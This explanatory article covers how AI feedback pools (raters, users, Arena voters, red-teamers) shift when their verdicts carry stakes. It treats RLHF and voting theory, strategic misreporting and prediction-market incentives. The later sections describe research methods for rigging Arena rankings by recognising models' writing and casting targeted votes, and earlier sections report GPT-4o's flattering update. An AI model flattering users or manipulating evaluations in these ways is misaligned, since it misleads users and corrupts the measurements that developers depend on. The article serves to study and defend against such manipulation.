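# How human feedback pools change when their judgments carry high stakes

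## Who judges AI systems, and how such a group can change

A feedback pool is the set of people whose judgments an organisation collects to train, rank or test an AI system. Companies that build chatbots draw on four main pools. Paid raters compare a model's answers. Ordinary users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Members of the public vote on websites that rank models against each other. Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave to find its faults. Similar pools existed long before chatbots, such as the volunteers who edit Wikipedia and the shoppers who rate what they buy.

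The verdicts of these pools now matter far beyond the teams that collect them. A high rank helps a company promote a model, and ratings used in training change how the model answers everyone. A person's stakes in a pool are what they gain or lose when its verdict changes, such as money, reputation or influence over a model's behaviour. As the stakes rise, a pool may fill with people who want a particular result.

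### From a judgment to a model's behaviour

Most ratings by paid raters are used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rated higher. The rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. This is called pairwise comparison. Developers ask for choices instead of written answers because written answers cost far more and because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains, people are often better at picking between two answers than at writing a good one.

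The developer then trains a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer a person would prefer. It assigns each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In the usual form, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

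If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers. The raters take no part in this stage, but their choices still influence how the chatbot responds to prompts that no person judged.

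The formula does not identify the rater and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, implicitly assumes that all raters share one underlying preference. If half of them leave and people with different tastes replace them, the reward model fits the new mixture without any sign that the raters have changed.

The way developers collect comparisons gives them some protection against dishonest raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which three raters judge each pair, at $2 to $5 a comparison, and the developer discards pairs on which fewer than 70% of them agree. A two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so the developer keeps only unanimous judgments. A lone dishonest rater could get a comparison discarded but could not reverse it. The guide also suggests AI judges as a substitute, at a tenth of the price. *Decoding Alignment*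 (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents of six model families, found that developers increasingly rely on model-generated data.

User ratings can also enter training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The training included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users' opinions also decided the launch. OpenAI went ahead because a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

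Votes on a public ranking site can affect a model's rank without affecting its training. On Arena, known in 2024 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for one or for a tie, and only then learns which models they were. The site then fits the formula above with one score per model instead of one per answer, and sorts the models by score (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*). Companies care about the result, and Google's chief scientist has cited a high Arena score as proof of a successful release.

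Numbers matter much less in red-teaming, since one serious finding can delay a product. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because its evaluations could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The next month the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, shortly before an expected October launch, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Both decisions followed in-house tests, but OpenAI also uses outside red-teamers before major launches, and their findings also bear on whether to release a model.

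### Who gets in

The pools differ most in how hard they are to enter.

| Pool | Who recruits | Who pays | Who may join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | The developer, or a labelling firm that it hires | The developer | People who pass the recruiter's screening |
| Public voters | Nobody; visitors come of their own accord | Nobody; visitors use the models for free | Nearly anyone with a web browser |
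| Users of AI products | Nobody; people come for the product | Nobody; some users pay the developer | Anyone with access to the product |
| Red-teamers | The developer, or the organiser of a contest | The developer or a sponsor; some people volunteer | Staff, invited specialists, sometimes the public |

Screening can be strict, and it also shapes which opinions researchers collect. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle personal information, researchers hired 599 raters through the recruitment site Prolific and accepted only graduates with a long record of approved work there. Chalkidis notes that in its early work OpenAI chose contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, whereas Anthropic chose the most active workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks and did not filter on agreement.

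Labelling firms put some distance between developers and raters. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) used 40 external raters whom the researchers could not speak to directly. The researchers sent their comments to an intermediary, who decided what to pass on. A developer in that position depends on the firm to notice if the people doing the work have changed.

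### Four routes to a different pool

An interested contributor is someone who gains from a particular verdict, whether or not they act on that interest. In a pool of 1,000 people who each give one judgment, 50 interested contributors supply 5% of the judgments.

That share would rise to 21% if another 200 interested people joined. It can also grow without anyone joining. If 750 of the disinterested members lose patience and leave, the original 50 supply 20% of the remaining judgments. If nobody joins or leaves but the 50 start giving 20 judgments each, they supply just over half. An operator who watches only for suspicious new accounts would miss the last two changes.

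The operator can also change the pool by recruiting differently. A developer that replaces general crowd workers with practising doctors brings in new interests as well as new expertise, even if no one schemed to join the pool.

All four are composition changes, meaning they alter who contributes or how much each kind of person contributes. A pool's output can also change because the same people behave differently. They may rate more carefully or more kindly, or they may turn to strategic rating, which means giving a judgment they do not hold in order to influence the result. The remedy depends on which kind of change has happened. Better screening, for example, does little about members who joined honestly and later learned to rate strategically.

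### Telling new members from new behaviour

Labour economists have had to separate the same two effects. In 1994 and 1995 the Safelite Glass Corporation moved its windscreen installers from hourly wages to pay per window, and Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, used monthly records on 3,707 installers to trace the result. Output per worker rose by 36%. When he compared each installer only with the same installer's earlier record, the rise was 20%. So a little over half of the gain came from people working harder or faster. Lazear put the rest down to a changed workforce, as the new pay helped the company to keep and hire its most productive installers. (Lazear read both percentages straight off a logarithmic scale. Converted, they are about 43% and 22%, which probably explains why the journal version, Lazear (2000), gives a total of 44%.)

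Paid sick hours at the same company fell by almost 60%, yet individual installers took about as much sick leave as before. Those who took the most had left, and the company had hired people who took less. The change in pay thus affected sick leave almost entirely by changing who worked there, whereas it had affected the other measure mainly by changing how people behaved. This is a good reason to measure the two effects rather than guess which is larger.

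Ratings on one online labour market rose mainly because raters changed their behaviour, rather than because the group of raters changed. For ten months, employers gave freelancers private scores, which the platform promised not to show to the freelancer or to other employers. In March 2015 the platform began to publish averages of these scores. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) found that the scores then began to climb, while the tone of employers' written comments hardly changed. Among less active users, the gap between the actual score and the score predicted from the comments widened by 0.17 points on a ten-point scale, and by 0.14 points when the researchers compared each employer only with itself. Most of the shift therefore came from the same employers giving more generous scores once a low score could hurt someone.

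Both analyses needed a dated record for each contributor, from before and after the change. With such records, an analyst can hold the membership fixed to see how much of the shift remains, and check whether a few members have begun to supply more of the judgments. A comparison group whose stakes stayed the same would also help, because in an AI pool the models, prompts and instructions to raters may all change from month to month, and any of these could affect the ratings.

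Outsiders seldom have this kind of information about the people who rate AI systems. Early papers from OpenAI and Anthropic describe who the companies' raters were and how they were hired. Chalkidis found almost no such detail in recent documents, some of which leave it unclear whether the company used human ratings at all. Readers of those documents could not tell whether a rater pool was stable or had been captured.

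### Interest and expertise

A pool of people with a stake in the outcome may still judge well. A patient with a chronic illness has a stake in what a chatbot tells people about that illness, and also knows things about it that a neutral rater would miss.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied this trade-off among the scientists who assess grant proposals for the US National Institutes of Health. They were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area, and the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Li concludes that seeking impartial reviewers could make funding decisions worse. The result probably carries over to specialists who rate medical answers. It is much less reassuring about compensated contributors, people whom an outside party pays to contribute, openly or in secret, because they may have the bias without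 the expertise.

### Why interested contributors are hard to find

Operators cannot infer a person's motive from a single judgment, since someone who profits from a vote for one model may sincerely think it is better. They therefore look for indirect signs, such as bursts of votes, accounts that act together, or unusual rating patterns.

These signs are ambiguous because they can also come from careless people voting at random or careful people disagreeing. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and no time limit to assess answers to open-ended questions, and found that they agreed very little. A hired voter could therefore avoid detection by asking open-ended questions.

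When compensated accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag more innocent accounts than compensated ones. Suppose that 1% of a pool's 10,000 accounts are compensated, and that a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 compensated accounts and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are compensated, is 90/585, or about 15%. Precision is this low because innocent accounts outnumber compensated ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate produces many errors. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent accounts, its precision would still be only about 48%.

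An operator that banned all 585 accounts would remove more than five honest members for every compensated one, so the bans would themselves reduce the number of disinterested people in the pool. The number of flags also overstates the problem, since 585 flags amount to nearly 6% of the pool, about six times the true share. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting the rate of wrong flags from the flagged share, then dividing by the difference between the rate of correct detection and the rate of wrong flags: (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%. However, the result is sensitive to small errors in the rate of wrong flags. If the analyst took that rate to be 5.5% instead of 5%, the same 585 flags would yield an estimate of 0.4%. Measuring the rate properly requires a sample of accounts whose motives are known from other evidence, and operators may not have one.

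### Three claims that need different evidence

Worries about a feedback pool can mean any of three things:

- Capture is possible: a person who tried could move the pool's output. A simulation, a staged attack or a mathematical proof about misreporting can establish this.
- Interested people have joined. This takes evidence about actual contributors, such as payment records, disclosed employers, or flags from a detector of known precision.
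- The output has changed as a result. This takes a comparison with what the pool would have produced without them.

People often treat evidence of one of these as evidence of another. Zhao and colleagues switched a tenth of the votes in a public Arena dataset to favour a chosen model, and the model rose several places. They also got automated votes past the live site's bot checks, casting them all as ties to avoid distorting the ranking. These results are good evidence that capture was possible in 2024, but they don't show that any company had attempted it.

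People with a stake in the results can also join a pool without changing its output, because they are too few or because they push for opposite results. A pool's output can also go wrong when nobody has joined to influence it. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 partly to users' ordinary tendency to favour agreeable answers, and described no campaign to cause it.

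## What theory predicts when raters care about the result

Political scientists have long asked why anyone votes in a large election, where one vote almost never decides the result. *Safe Voting* (2020), a paper on elections with absent voters and fake accounts, traces the question back to Riker and Ordeshook, who in 1968 treated voting as a weighing of costs and benefits. Their calculation carries over to feedback pools with little change. A person contributes when

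pB + D > C.

B is what the preferred outcome is worth to the person, p is how much one judgment raises the probability of that outcome, D is the satisfaction of contributing, and C is the time and effort it takes to contribute.

### The decision to take part

Suppose a vote costs $0.50 and raises the probability of the preferred outcome by 0.0001. Someone who takes no pleasure in voting gains from it only if the outcome is worth more than $0.50 / 0.0001 = $5,000 to them. Few visitors to a ranking site have that much at stake. An employee with shares in a developer might, or someone who has bet on which model will rank first.

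Higher stakes raise B for these people and leave it at zero for everyone else. Suppose there are 10,000 potential voters, 200 of whom have an interest in the result, and one person in ten enjoys voting enough to do it for its own sake. At low stakes 1,000 people vote, and 20 of them (2%) are interested. Once the outcome is worth more than $5,000 to each of the 200, they all vote. The 980 disinterested voters still vote, so the interested share rises to 200 out of 1,180, or 17%.

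A larger pool weakens the incentive to vote because each vote is less likely to change the result. If n other voters each have a 50% chance of choosing either of two models, one more vote shifts a model's probability of winning by about 0.4/√n. With 10,000 other voters, that is 0.004, so the outcome has to be worth $125 to a voter to justify a vote that costs $0.50. With a million, it has to be worth $1,250. Lopsided contests discourage voters far more. If each of 10,000 other voters has a 52% chance of favouring the same model, the outcome has to be worth nearly $380,000. Theory therefore predicts that voters who care about the result will concentrate on contests where the two models are almost level.

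A pool's size protects it less against someone who can vote repeatedly than against someone who can vote only once. In a large, close contest, a second vote takes about as much effort as the first and changes the probability of the result by about as much, so a person who gains from casting one vote will usually gain from casting many.

Nobody observes D directly, and it has to explain nearly all the voting by people with nothing at stake. So the formula predicts changes in turnout better than the level of turnout.

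### When misreporting pays

After joining the pool, a rater with a stake in the result must decide whether to rate honestly. A method for combining judgments is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether RLHF has this property.

The paper models k raters, each of whom judges a fixed list of paired answers. Each rater scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as brevity or warmth, using their own weights. An honest rater's choices follow the logistic formula that reward models use. A strategic rater chooses as if their weights were different. Raters care about how the finished model behaves, and the developer wants the model that gives the highest average of the raters' true scores.

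Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two research methods designed for raters with differing tastes are not strategyproof. One of these methods maximises total score. In their counterexample to it, one rater cares only about the first feature (say, brevity) and another only about the second (say, warmth). Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
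|---|---|---|
| Brevity rater's true score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth rater's true score | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Brevity rater's score when pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the pretence | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The pretence switches the result from A to B. The brevity rater gains 0.25 and the warmth rater loses 0.5.

A single strategic rater can cause the method to choose a far worse answer for the group. With eleven raters, the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct could look like this. Ten raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1 each, and the eleventh cares only about slang. Answer A scores almost 1 for accuracy, so its true total is about 10. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for slang and almost 1 for emoji, which no rater values. The eleventh rater falsely reports a weight of 10 for emoji, the highest that the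 method allows. B's reported total then slightly exceeds A's, and the true total falls from about 10 to 0.01. The possible loss grows without limit as the cap on weights rises. However, this strategy needs a cap far above the honest raters' weights, so a developer who set a lower one would reduce the damage.

Raters in these comparisons convey the strength of their preferences only by how consistently they choose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found that raters can gain by exaggerating this consistency in standard RLHF too, where the developer pools everyone's comparisons. A rater with a mild preference might honestly choose the favoured answer 73% of the time. Choosing it every time pulls the AI model further towards that rater's taste, and in the paper's theoretical model any exaggeration helps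 the rater. If everyone's honest choices are already fully consistent, nobody can exaggerate, and pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a standard reward model, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule.

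Suppose that three raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to A and A to C. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in all of them, for an average of 80%. B averages 70%. If the two supporters of B falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's average drops to 60% and B wins, even though they answered truthfully about B and C had no chance of winning.

These two results differ because they assume training ends differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume the developer looks for the top-scoring answer, so a few false votes can change which answer wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the model keeps giving both answers, roughly as often as raters chose each, so a false vote for C over A makes the model give C more often. Developers push models towards high scores, but seldom all the way, so real systems probably lie somewhere in between.

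Requiring a method to be strategyproof can make its results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, which is 1% with 100 raters. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, under which a strategyproof voting rule with three or more options must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Rules that use chance can only mix these two types. A rule that follows one rater does badly when the other 99 agree on something else.

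Such splits may be rare in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship, a strategyproof rule under which the model copies a randomly chosen rater. They used four sets of real human choices, including the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot answers. The rule lost only a limited part of the best achievable total, mainly because the raters did not disagree as extremely as the worst case requires.

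### The mean and the median

Averaging causes much of the trouble. Suppose three raters believe that an answer deserves 2, 3 and 4. The mean of their honest scores is 3, but the third rater can raise it to 4, the score they want, by reporting 7. The median, or middle value, stays at 3 however high the third rater's report is. They can change it only by reporting less than 3, which moves it further from the score they want.

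The median stops protecting the result once raters with a stake in it are a majority. If the original three raters stay honest and four or more newcomers all report 10, the median is 10.

| Newcomers reporting 10 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 |

While the newcomers are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest scores. When they make up four of the seven raters, the median jumps to 10 and is more distorted than the mean, which is 7. The newcomers may even be sincere. A strategyproof rule gives people a reason to report what they want, but it does not stop people who all want the same thing from joining.

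Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins, because each estimate comes from a limited number of noisy choices.

The method is only approximately strategyproof. The bound on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling n halves it. The model approaches the best possible one as both the number of raters and the comparisons per rater grow. Extra raters bring the median closer to the average but also increase the bound on estimation error. To keep that bound from rising when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to judge about four times as many pairs.

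These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The developer must know which features matter and be able to adjust each one independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them longer. Each rater's comparisons must also cover the whole range of ways the model could behave. When stakes rise, the most doubtful assumption is that the raters represent the population whose preferences the developer wants to serve. If many people have joined the pool because they have a stake in the result, the method will learn their preferences instead of the population's.

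### Paying for honesty

Payments can change the incentive to lie. One family of schemes, named VCG after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges people for the loss that their report causes to others. In the example with brevity and warmth, the warmth rater lost 0.5 because of the pretence. Charging the liar 0.5 would more than cancel the liar's gain of 0.25. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical, and a chatbot company seems unlikely to charge users for their ratings.

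Other schemes pay a bonus for answers that look honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, devised for questions with no answer key. They score each person's report against what other people report or expect others to report. This works less well when many raters collude, because coordinated accounts can raise each other's scores. An outside sponsor can also offer more than the bonus. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, also considers effort, since a rater who clicks at random to save time can spoil the data without wanting any particular result.

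*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposed rewarding raters with influence instead of money. Each rater states a probability that one answer is better. The system later learns which answer was better and cuts the rater's weight in proportion to the squared error. A rater who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so the rater expects to keep more influence by being honest.

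The scheme needs a true answer to check raters' judgments against. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) extends it to questions such as whether a road was congested, which can be checked afterwards with sensors in the road surface. There is no such check for which of two poems is better. The proof also assumes that raters want as much influence as possible over the whole period. Someone who wants one particular verdict could answer honestly for months and then use the influence they had built up to lie once.

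Money can also change who wants to contribute. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students a 50-question test. Students averaged about 28 correct answers with no bonus, 23 with a bonus of a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, and about 35 with a full shekel. The small payment seems to have weakened the students' own reasons for trying without giving them a strong enough new one. In the participation formula, this is a fall in D. A volunteer with a D of $0.60 and a cost of $0.50 takes part. If a $0.10 payment cuts D to $0.30, the volunteer leaves, while an interested contributor who expects to gain $2 stays.

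However, the students were already taking part, so the experiment measured effort and not entry. Evidence on who chooses to take part is more favourable to payment. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, in *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that rewards increased donations without increasing the share of ineligible donors. A substantial part of the increase came from donors who had left neighbouring drives that offered no reward. Payment may therefore help the pool that offers it while drawing people away from a nearby pool that relies on goodwill. Neither study involved people judging AI systems, and the size of the effect there is unknown.

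### When anyone can join

The theorems on misreporting assume a fixed set of raters and describe how they behave, without explaining how they joined the pool. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), research on rater incentives typically assumes a pool of contracted professionals.

Who joins the rater pool matters even if everyone is honest. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a model trained by pooled RLHF has the same average effect on each person as random dictatorship, which answers each question by drawing a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. If people with a stake in the result supply 21% of the judgments on every question, they in effect decide 21% of the answers. Random dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, for any weights the designer fixes in advance, but in ordinary RLHF the weights depend on who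 joins the pool.

Voting theorists have studied an extreme form of entry, in which one person poses as many. They call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting extra votes under other names, and computer scientists call the fake identities Sybils. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) proved that when extra identities are free, hardly any useful rule is false-name-proof. With two options, a false-name-proof rule that treats both alike and never leaves people worse off for voting can respond only to unanimous votes, so it has to toss a coin even when the vote is 100 to 1.

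Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, considered a milder attack, in which the extra ballots merely repeat the voter's real one. To stop even this, a voting rule must ensure that a duplicate ballot doesn't help the person who casts it. The duplicate can't hurt that person either, because then an honest voter who shared the opinion would do better to stay at home. So a duplicate can have no effect, and the result can depend on which opinions are present but not on how many people hold them.

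Charging for extra identities makes majority voting workable again, at least against people who act alone. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) gave each person one free vote and set the cost of each extra vote at c, a fraction of the value of winning. Under the best rule, a unanimous choice always wins. Otherwise, the leading option wins with probability ½ + c × its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With c = 0.15, a lead of one vote wins 65% of the time and a lead of four always wins. An extra vote never adds more than c to the chance of winning, so its benefit never exceeds its cost. As the electorate grows, close results become rarer and the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

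Rising stakes weaken this defence, because c is the cost of an extra account as a fraction of the prize. If an extra account costs $0.50 and winning is worth $5,000, c is 0.0001, and only a lead of 5,000 votes guarantees victory. If the prize grows to $50,000, the required lead rises to 50,000 votes. The operator has to make accounts more expensive or accept more coin-tossing.

Groups can get round the rule by sharing costs. If the two options have two votes each and c = 0.15, A's two supporters could each buy one more vote and raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Each supporter gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such groups, but it performs poorly. When c = 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of favouring A, it picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

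*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a different approach, which tolerates some fake voters by keeping the status quo unless a supermajority votes against it. If 20 of every 100 votes are fake, requiring more than 60 votes for a change ensures that it cannot pass without the support of more than half of the 80 genuine voters. If more than about a third of the votes are fake, the threshold needed is so high that genuine voters cannot reach it even when they all agree. A ranking site that adopted such a rule would favour whichever model was already on top.

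All these defences target people who use more than one identity. They don't address 200 separate people who each join under their own name and vote once, sincerely, because the result has begun to matter to them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators, red-teamers and users as an electorate that may have reasons to steer the model, and treats how a platform samples them as part of the design, along with the incentives and the voting rule.

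## Arena: public votes that rank AI models

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By October 2026, investors valued it at $3.1 billion. If higher stakes draw people with an interest in the outcome into a feedback pool, Arena is a likely place to find them, because nobody screens the voters and the ranking is worth money to a growing number of people.

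Two Berkeley researchers founded the company, which raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The January investors valued it at $1.7 billion. In October it raised a further $200 million at nearly double that valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, counts 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, twice as many as in January.

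### From votes to points

Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but only blind votes count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Blind voting is an important protection because a person who wants one company to win must first work out which answer came from that company's model.

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the statisticians' name for the formula that reward models use. It reports them on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. On this scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of their contests equal to

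1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of contests.

Suppose a model has won 55% of 10,000 votes against rivals of equal strength. Its lead over them is 400 × log₁₀(5,500/4,500), or about 35 points. If dishonest voters add 500 wins, the lead grows to 400 × log₁₀(6,000/4,500), or about 50 points, a gain of 15. The same 500 votes would add many more points for a model with far fewer honest votes, and almost none for a model with far more.

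| Honest votes, 55% of them wins | Lead before | Lead after 500 dishonest wins | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 147 | 112 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 36 | under 2 |

The real calculation is more complicated because Arena fits all its models' scores together, and the models face opponents of different strengths. But a dishonest vote still has less effect as honest votes accumulate.

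### Who gains from a high rank

AI developers were the first to have a stake in the votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a high rank brings substantial promotional benefits. A high rank probably helps a young company attract investors too. Developers also test unreleased models on the site under codenames and use the votes to help choose which version to launch.

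Arena has had a financial stake of its own since September 2025, when it began selling developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how its visitors judge their models. By June 2026 the service was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Customers pay according to how much testing they do, so Arena earns more when the companies it ranks test more models. This income gives Arena a strong reason to keep the votes credible, but also less reason to publicise any rigging it finds.

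Prediction markets have given people with no connection to AI companies a stake in Arena's rankings. On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. In November 2024, Kalshi (2024) filed the terms of a contract on the gap in Arena points between the best OpenAI model and the best Google model. Another Kalshi contract pays traders who picked the model that ranks first at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on a set date. Polymarket had a similar contract that used the scores at noon on June 30, 2026, according to the copy of its rules in Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model*. The brokerage app Robinhood offered a weekly version, and Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) told customers that payment would usually arrive within an hour of the result.

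The fixed minute could help someone who wants to cheat, because under the rules in Kalshi's *AISPIKE*, a contract on Arena's scores, later corrections to the ranking do not affect the payout. Dishonest votes would only have to stay in the count until the contract expired. Kalshi's contract on the top model starts from a version of the ranking in which models can share a place when their scores are too close to separate statistically. If two models share first place, the one with the higher score wins, so a fraction of a point can decide who gets paid even though it is almost no evidence of which model is better.

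The sums in these markets are modest compared with what a developer might gain from a successful launch. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists $89,000 of trading by 378 people on that contract. Kalshi sets an accountability level of $25,000 per trader on each outcome of its contract on the top model. An accountability level is normally the point at which an exchange may start asking about a trader's position.

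Even so, a trader could gain far more than the votes cost. A contract priced at 3 cents returns about 33 times the stake if the model finishes first, but it is cheap because the model is far behind, and closing a wide gap takes many votes. A near-tie is more tempting. If the second-place model trades at 40 cents, $10,000 buys 25,000 contracts, which earn a $15,000 profit if that model finishes first. The participation calculation predicts dishonest votes in contests like this, where the prize is large and the result is close.

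### The Spotify bets of June 2026

Kalshi also ran a market on which song Spotify users in the United States would stream most in June 2026, and traders put about $3 million into it. On Monday 29 June, streams of *Earrings*, by Malcolm Todd, rose by about 70% in a day and took the song to the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it did not believe came from genuine listeners, and the song fell back to fourth. By then Kalshi had settled the market on the inflated figures and paid the winners, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity on prediction market* (2026). CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026) dates the removal to Wednesday 1 July.

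Traders had reportedly put the song's chances below 3% before the surge, so a winning bet paid roughly 30 times the stake, according to Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams*.

Caleb Davies, a trader who studies Spotify's figures to place his own bets, flagged the jump in streams as suspicious. He put the odds of such a jump happening by chance at one in 77 octillion, The Next Web (2026) reported. That number should not be taken literally, because it assumes that daily changes in streams follow a bell curve, which doesn't account for why songs sometimes take off. But Spotify's investigation also concluded that bots had produced a large share of the disputed streams.

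Nobody proved that bettors ran the bots. Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* notes that this was only an accusation, and Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) calls the manipulation alleged. Kalshi said it was investigating. The reports do not suggest that Todd or his team took part.

The case is fairly similar to a bet on Arena, since both contracts depend on a count that the public produces and both settle at a set time. Arena is harder to rig in one respect, because a bot can play any song, but an Arena voter cannot choose which models appear. The case also suggests that people with money at stake can do good as well as harm. Davies's financial interest in the chart gave him both the knowledge to spot the anomaly and a reason to report it.

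### Simulated attacks

Researchers have tested how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model up Arena's ranking. They ran the attacks on copies of past voting data, so the live ranking was not affected.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, first tested whether a voter could identify models in a blind vote. Models have recognisable habits of wording, and a simple program trained on samples of their writing could pick out a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then added a simulated attacker to about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time, voted for it whenever it seemed to appear, and otherwise did not vote. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions, counting each submitted prompt as an interaction whether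 or not a vote followed.

| Model (rank at the start) | Votes it already had | Dishonest votes to reach first place | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental (2nd) | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (3rd) | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini (4th) | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5th) | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

An attacker needs about 65 interactions for each vote because they cannot choose which models compete. The list has roughly 130 models and each contest includes two, so the target model appears about once in 65 tries. A site can therefore watch for people who submit thousands of prompts but seldom vote.

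Models near the bottom were easier to move, mainly because they had fewer votes. The attacker used 381 dishonest votes to raise the lowest-ranked model in the test, which had 2,443 votes, by four places.

Min and colleagues found a way for an attacker to avoid most of the wait for the target model to appear. Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between any two models slightly shifts the other models' scores. If a rival of the target loses to a third model, for example, the rival's score falls and the target may overtake it. An attacker who can recognise all the models can therefore use every contest, including those without the target.

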